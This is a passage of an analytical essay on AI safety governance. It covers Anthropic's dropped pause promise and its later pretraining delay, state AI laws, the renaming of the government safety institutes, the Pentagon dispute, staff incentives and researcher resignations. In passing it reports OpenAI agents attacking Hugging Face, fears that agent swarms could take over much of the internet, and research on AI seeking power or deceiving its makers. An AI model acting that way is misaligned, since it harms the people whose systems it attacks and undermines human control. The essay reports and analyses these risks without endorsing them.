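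Amodei's reply also shows how far Anthropic had moved from what Moskovitz and Branwen thought they had heard. He wrote that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. A month later he added in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company behind the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can raise standards from second place, racing for first has smaller benefits, while the downsides remain.

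### A pause that nobody had promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development considerably since about that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Anthropic had had less severe incidents of its own.

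He also explained why he saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Changed circumstances plausibly explain his change of view. But the timing of version 3.0 looks unfortunate, because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause seven months before its chief executive decided that slowing down had become urgent.

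On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and protection against theft than the company then had. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment.

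The decision closely resembles what the 2023 policy would have required. The safeguards were not good enough for the next model, so the company waited. One of the two purposes of waiting was to protect the model's weights, although Anthropic had said in February that it could not promise security against the strongest attackers on its own.

Anthropic also acted before its rivals had agreed to do the same, which weakens the claim that it could not pause alone without falling too far behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic may have lost less ground by pausing then than it usually would have. Commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that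 autumn, and suspects that Chinese companies had begun to fall further behind. If so, Anthropic slowed down when the others had already slowed, which fits its February policy better than its 2023 one.

Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. A company that has just finished pretraining one set of models may want to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway, and could describe this normal gap in its schedule as a safety measure. Others replied that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for a very small gain, and that an employee would probably expose the deception. The transfer of more than 100 staff also counts in Anthropic's favour, because it would take a lot of effort just to disguise a gap. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and these evaluators may be able to confirm what happened.

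The delay shows that insiders can act on a norm after their company has stopped promising to. It is also a reason not to read too much into the February rewrite, which never prevented Anthropic from pausing. Version 3.1 explicitly leaves the company free to pause whenever it sees fit. But the 2023 promise also helped other people plan, because rivals, governments and employees could read the policy and work out roughly when Anthropic was supposed to stop. They learned of the 2026 delay only after it had begun, and they have no comparable rule for predicting the next one.

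In what sounds like a new promise, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Outsiders can't check this the way they could check the old if-then rules, because it depends on what the company believes.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic could achieve with a lead of a few weeks. According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to work on alignment, but that lead will probably be less than a month. If the lead is that short, a pause at the moment of greatest danger would have to be even shorter than this one, unless competitors agreed to join.

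### What did Anthropic's rivals copy?

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. California, New York and the European Union have now made parts of this voluntary practice law by requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

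Anthropic was only one of the causes. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. Some of the 11 might have written one without Anthropic's example, although having a working model to copy probably helped. The bioweapon filters are a clearer test of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic says that some companies introduced similar filters after it built its own to meet ASL-3, and it is harder to find a government that had asked for those. CA23, who opposes the strategy overall, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

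Frameworks are also easier to copy than to carry out, because a company has to do very little until a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, the first company to write one, withdrew its most demanding promise as that moment approached. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as the reason, without adding risk reports or roadmaps in exchange. If rivals copy Anthropic's stricter rules, they can be expected to follow when it loosens them.

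The strategy could do more harm than good even if every safety practice spread as Amodei hopes. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate for the second. The 11 frameworks are evidence about the first race. Nobody has similarly counted how many months Anthropic's models have taken off its rivals' schedules, so nobody can say whether the rivals are safer on balance.

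## What happened when AI safety entered government?

Companies can rewrite their own safety policies, so many people in the safety community wanted governments to test and regulate AI models. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to build "God-like AI". Two months later the British government put him in charge of a new taskforce on the most advanced models.

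When Hogarth arrived, his department employed one researcher with experience of such models. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and two non-profits that study catastrophic risks from AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Its advisers included Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But three of the first seven advisers came from the national security services, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

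The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In a review of its first year, AISI reported having more than 30 technical researchers. Its leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI.

The United States set up a similar institute inside the Commerce Department. The political philosopher Rob Reich started there in April 2024, on the same day as Christiano, and describes it in his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the department paid for it with whatever money it could spare. Stanford University lent Reich to the government at no charge.

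Both institutes could test a model before its release but could not block it. Companies gave them access voluntarily, and Reich thought the arrangement suited the companies, which could say that they were not the only ones checking their models and might be better protected if something went wrong. He worried that the public would mistake testing for certification that a model was safe. The arrangement resembles Selznick's formal co-optation, since insiders tested the models but did not control whether they were released. The insiders still gained valuable access, because governments had previously known very little about unreleased models.

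### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

On 11 February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, changed the name of Britain's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would gain a team on criminal misuse. He also retained the safety community's central worry, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

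Kyle told MPs in a statement that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). The makeup of the first advisory board supports their account, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute's original mandate covered social harms too. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

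People who worried about bias lost the most. Bias had never been a priority for those who feared extinction, and their work went on much as before. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It dropped the broader work on safety and fairness and took on two new duties, studying foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which leaves less room for work on dangers nobody has yet seen,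 such as losing control of a very capable system.

Kyle and Lutnick made these decisions on behalf of elected governments, and there is little sign that insiders asked for them. Rewriting an agency's remit changes what its staff may work on, but not necessarily what they believe. The two conversions are therefore poor evidence that the safety community itself has changed.

Insiders may still have helped the American institute survive the changes. Reich called it "a helpful feature" that the institute had concentrated on national security, because any administration would want to know whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Insiders may have chosen that focus partly because it was politically safe, but it also matched what many of them already thought most important, so the choice is weak evidence of their motives.

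Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that a new name would achieve little on its own. In his view, the community had succeeded in 2023 because its experts gave politicians their first serious lesson in AI and could attach their own proposals to it. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and they could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

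### From licences to published plans

The community's most ambitious legislative aim in 2023 was to require licences for the most capable AI models. In May, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should issue them. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several research institutes, discussed requiring developers to obtain a licence before deploying such a model. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

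SB 1047 instead aimed to make developers legally responsible for catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 with support from the Center for AI Safety's political arm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed an outside audit every year and a way to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or similar harm, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue those who broke the rules.

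OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly so that the state could not punish inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of them, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and ignored how people would use them.

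The non-profit and Anthropic both said they wanted to prevent catastrophes. The bill would have regulated Anthropic but not the non-profit, and Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement, as one would expect if its position influenced its judgement. Its stated reason was also sensible, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked and officials might have required the wrong ones.

After the veto, Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, modeled on companies' own safety frameworks. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

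| Measure | Main duties of the largest developers | Who can stop a dangerous release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down, undergo yearly audits | The law itself forbids it, and the attorney general can sue |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The developer |
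| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer, though an auditor may expose a problem |
| Federal controls (2026) | Give the government early access to top models, officially by choice | In practice, the federal government |

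The difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 matters most when a company wants to weaken its safety commitments. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 53, the developer must follow that framework, but it may publish a weaker one with an explanation and then release the model. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable, regardless of the framework. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

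The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar rule, which prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law, and the prohibition was removed.

The advocates gave up licensing and liability because they lost, even though their original reasons still supported both. This looks more like compromise than drift, because they asked for more when they saw a chance. Yearly audits, which had failed with SB 1047, returned in Illinois in July 2026. By that summer, Anthropic had also proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

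Leicht had advised against using up political influence on state laws. He thought they would have little effect on how AI developed and would give opponents examples of bad regulation to blame on the safety movement. Three states have since passed such laws, but none of the laws lets officials stop a release, so he may still be right about their limited effect.

### The government starts deciding which models come out

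The power to stop a release returned in June 2026 under President Trump, whose administration had taken office opposed to AI regulation. That month he signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, until 1 July. Axios attributes the withdrawal to a security vulnerability that the White House thought more serious than Anthropic did. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

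An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system. Its title includes the phrase "many open questions", and officials were still refusing to release information about the testing framework in early November, according to The Information.

The community had therefore got something close to its 2023 aim, but without published criteria that would let outsiders judge a decision. The vulnerability may have justified withdrawing the models. But Anthropic had lobbied for regulation more than any rival and was suing the government when the Commerce Department acted, so without such criteria it is hard to tell whether the department acted for safety or to punish the company.

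### How the limits on military work shrank

The lawsuit concerned an older norm against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, published a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use these weapons. DeepMind, its founders and Elon Musk signed it. The pledge did not restrict other military work.

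Thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in 2018 the company announced that it would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses altogether.

OpenAI removed that ban in January 2024. It still forbade using its tools to develop weapons or injure people, but said that some national security work, such as making important software more secure, fitted its mission. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, helped write the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI in an increasingly difficult world.

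After 2018, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI accelerated, so altered circumstances explain part of the change. But neither company had said beforehand that international rivalry would exempt it from its rule, and the argument about democracies could justify almost any work for a democratic army. Both companies also stood to gain financially. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The evidence fits a mixture of altered circumstances and drift, and there is no good way to measure how much each contributed.

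Anthropic never had a general ban on military use. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

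### Anthropic says no to the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The second reason is weaker than the 2018 pledge because it would no longer apply if Claude became reliable. The pledge's signers also objected in principle to letting machines decide whom to kill.

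The Pentagon held that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use what they buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argues that commanders cannot rely on an important supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* replies that hardly any federal law covers military AI, so a limit to "lawful" uses excludes very little. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but readers can check his claim about the law.

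Thayer's worry is weaker because Anthropic could not have interfered with an operation. The court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the military had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or see what anyone asked it. Anthropic therefore also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was obeying the two restrictions the company had fought to keep.

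On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Although that label would mark the company as a danger to national security, he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

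Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and Platformer concluded that the race to the top had failed in military work. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the norm evidently had supporters in companies that no longer enforced it.

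### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off access within days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic threatened far more, because the cloud companies that supply its computing power also work for the military.

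By September 2026, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic, according to its chief technology officer (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The Pentagon expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos. Private investors also remained interested, valuing Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

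Anthropic opposed the Pentagon, a paying customer, after hearing its specific threats, which is strong evidence against resource dependence on the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about the parties Anthropic depends on more heavily, such as its investors and suppliers of computing power. Anthropic's new safety policy, which no longer included the promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Refusing the Pentagon put government revenue at risk, but a long pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

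### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, according to Lawfare. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The only written justification was a four-page memo based on the idea that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

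On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other designation, by two votes to one. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had emphasized how unpredictable AI models are. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

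The two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where it was in May, when Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the company could not sign new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies. By July, members of Congress had included language in next year's defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

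On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

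## Do insiders change their minds, or do the people change?

Suppose 90 of a company's 100 founding staff believe it should stop work whenever its safeguards fall behind. The company then hires 900 people, of whom 30% agree. Support falls from 90% to 36% (360 of 1,000 employees), although nobody has changed their mind. If 60% of the recruits agreed, support would still fall to 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but fast growth has this effect whenever recruits care less about a norm than the founding staff did.

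Anthropic has grown far more than tenfold since late 2022. Vendrov recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that about forty people worked in its San Francisco office when he joined that year. By 30 September 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The workforce had tripled in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's own staffing study. So at least two thirds of the staff had been there for less than a year. This fits investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

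The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. New hires are therefore more likely to have worked elsewhere and to bring another company's habits, which is one way DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike.

These figures don't show what the newcomers believe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the safety community, but even they had mixed motives. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about human extinction. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and there was an awkward pause.

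Anthropic's leaders evidently worry about this too. According to Fortune, Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Others can presumably guess which answer the interviewer wants, so the question probably filters out fewer people than Anthropic would like.

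Staff turnover cannot by itself explain Anthropic's biggest change of policy, because Amodei ran the company both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise. The founders have a great deal of influence over such decisions, even if their views may barely affect the results of a survey of 5,300 people. Growth still puts pressure on those decisions, because a larger staff costs more. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026.

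### Does giving the money away help?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The sale created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). An employee whose savings are mostly company stock stands to lose money if a long safety delay lets a competitor get ahead.

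Many of the staff plan to give a lot of this money away. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part in a programme for donating shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. Staff have long made such pledges. Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him to pledge two thirds of his equity and mentioned that all the founders had made the pledge. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it.

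Pledging stock to charity makes an employee's motives less selfish, but she still wants the share price to go up. Suppose she owns $10 million of stock and pledges half, which Anthropic matches three to one, so charities can expect $20 million. If the company pauses and its share price halves, she loses $2.5 million of what she kept, and the charities lose $10 million. She might accept her own loss easily and still find it hard to support a pause that costs her favourite causes four times as much.

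On the other hand, people who give away most of a fortune probably care less about money than others do, which is a reason to trust their judgement somewhat more. The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion in total at the initial share price. But the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no deadline. Many of the founders' shares may be locked up until autumn 2027, so outsiders will have to wait to see how much they give.

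### The groups that expect donations

The staff's donations could also create dependence outside the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of the money will go to non-profits that test AI models, do alignment research or write policies for governing AI. Some of these groups are supposed to check Anthropic's work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's safety policy, acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to possible outside reviewers. The policy requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a group can hope for a donation without having such an interest.

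Non-profits differ in how they treat money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

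Donors can influence a movement without threatening anyone. If a thousand employees each support groups whose work they find sensible, few are likely to choose a group that wants to shut down their employer. The critical groups stay small while the others hire more staff, as may have happened in America when elite patrons funded mostly moderate civil rights groups.

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, thinks something like this has already happened. She has accused Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the suspicion is understandable. But a funder could also refuse because it thinks protests don't work. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which shows how few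 sources of money the field has.

The prospect of donations hasn't silenced everyone. The Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on Anthropic in November 2026, and MIRI's president signed it. Both groups have other donors, and neither was likely to be a favourite of Anthropic's staff, so they are a weak test. A better test would be whether a group that already gets much of its income from Anthropic employees would publish something that could hurt the company's share price.

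### Contracts that kept leavers quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for long-serving staff could be worth millions of dollars. One researcher refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

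Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about earned shares and had not known about it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares. It stopped using the clause and released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

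On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved acts that were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over safety, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 has since given some of these employees legal protection.

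These contracts also distort the evidence about whether insiders change their minds. People who leave over a broken norm are the most likely to say it was broken, so if only satisfied people can speak freely, outsiders will conclude that hardly anyone objected. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* suggested in 2024 that the contracts may have hidden further splits at OpenAI. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still have some of this effect. Vendrov, for example, chose which memories to publish partly based on what he thought his agreements with Anthropic allowed.

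### What do corporate safety researchers study?

An employer can also influence its researchers by making some subjects easier to study than others. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for this effect in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model.

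The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for mentions of problems that arise once people use the products, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and factual errors. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these. Six corporate papers concerned models' effects on people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or users forming relationships with a chatbot.

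Strauss and colleagues blame the imbalance on both commercial incentives and the safety community's ideas about extinction. Companies have reason not to publish evidence that their products hurt customers, and people who fear a future superintelligence tend to treat the model as the danger. The two explanations predict nearly the same pattern. An alignment researcher who joined a company and kept studying alignment would count towards the imbalance without having changed her priorities.

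The difference between 4% and 6% is also small, so working for a company can explain only part of the neglect. It varies a good deal by subject:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

These counts credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. The companies published more than their share of the papers on errors, perhaps because customers complain about errors. The study left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which sometimes discuss persuasion and similar risks. It therefore probably understates what the companies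 have studied, but not by enough to make these subjects common in their research.

Researchers outside the companies may also adapt to them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers that came with code. Academics who wrote with people from industry had questions and working habits closer to industry's, while purely academic teams remained distinct. Working together may have changed these academics, or they may already have worked like industry researchers before teaming up with them. The study covered AI in general, so safety researchers could differ.

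### One researcher leaves and another stays

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic after a total of three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity more credible, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

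Coxon argued that the companies' safety research was inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on. He could not have changed either of those things by doing his own job well.

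Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger, who kept his job after the reply, thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's reply is good evidence that at least one senior insider had not persuaded himself that the danger was small. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The early norm of speaking frankly about extinction seems to have survived rather well at Anthropic. The two men disagreed about what someone who takes the danger seriously should do. Career advisers in the community had recommended Hubinger's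 position for years, so his staying is not a sign of drift, even if the advice was wrong.

Smaller disappointments may be more common than principled resignations. Vendrov had expected to help decide how Anthropic could put its models to good use, but found it had mostly decided already. It was pursuing what he called boring uses, such as automating customer support, so that it could earn money, raise more and train bigger models. When he told his manager that he wasn't working on what he believed in, his manager suggested working longer hours so he could do that too.

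Vendrov also shows how hard it can be to tell persuasion from pressure. His colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, but he could not win an argument with them and decided to be more open-minded. He remembers this as suppressing his doubts. Someone else in his position might have decided the doubts were mistaken, and an observer could not easily have told which of them had learned something. His account covers about seven months in a junior job, and he warns readers not to take it as a portrait of the company.

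### What insiders say they gain

The best argument for taking such a job is that some decisions happen only inside the companies. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written constitution that describes it. An insider can help write such a document before the company uses it in training, rather than criticise it from outside. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision at length.

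Interconnects makes a more general case for staying. A small improvement to a system everybody uses may do more good than a perfectly safe system nobody uses. Researchers who leave to found a more careful company also lose years rebuilding what they had, and then need the same investors. It even suggests that some of them might do best to join Google, though they would have to accept being less important than they were when the companies were small.

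Insiders have also won resources. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers with persuading companies to spend significant computing power on alignment. Companies can take these resources back, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team found before they resigned. But outsiders cannot afford to do this research on the largest models, so an unreliable supply of computing power may still be better than none.

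These benefits are real, but they are mostly to alignment research and the quality of particular models. They do little to address Coxon's complaint about speed. A researcher could considerably improve Claude's character in the same year that her company's success pushed its competitors to move faster.

### MIRI and PauseAI go to the public

People who never took a job at an AI company changed their norms too. MIRI had spent most of its existence talking to researchers and donors. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the most powerful models. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, and later that year it said it wanted to convince governments to shut down frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which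 became a bestseller in 2025.

MIRI thus abandoned quiet persuasion without an AI company paying it to. It gave two main reasons: alignment research was going too slowly to succeed in time, and the public and officials had become much more willing to listen after ChatGPT. The first reason is something MIRI learned, and the second is a change in its circumstances. Both support the new strategy as a way to pursue MIRI's original aim of preventing a catastrophe.

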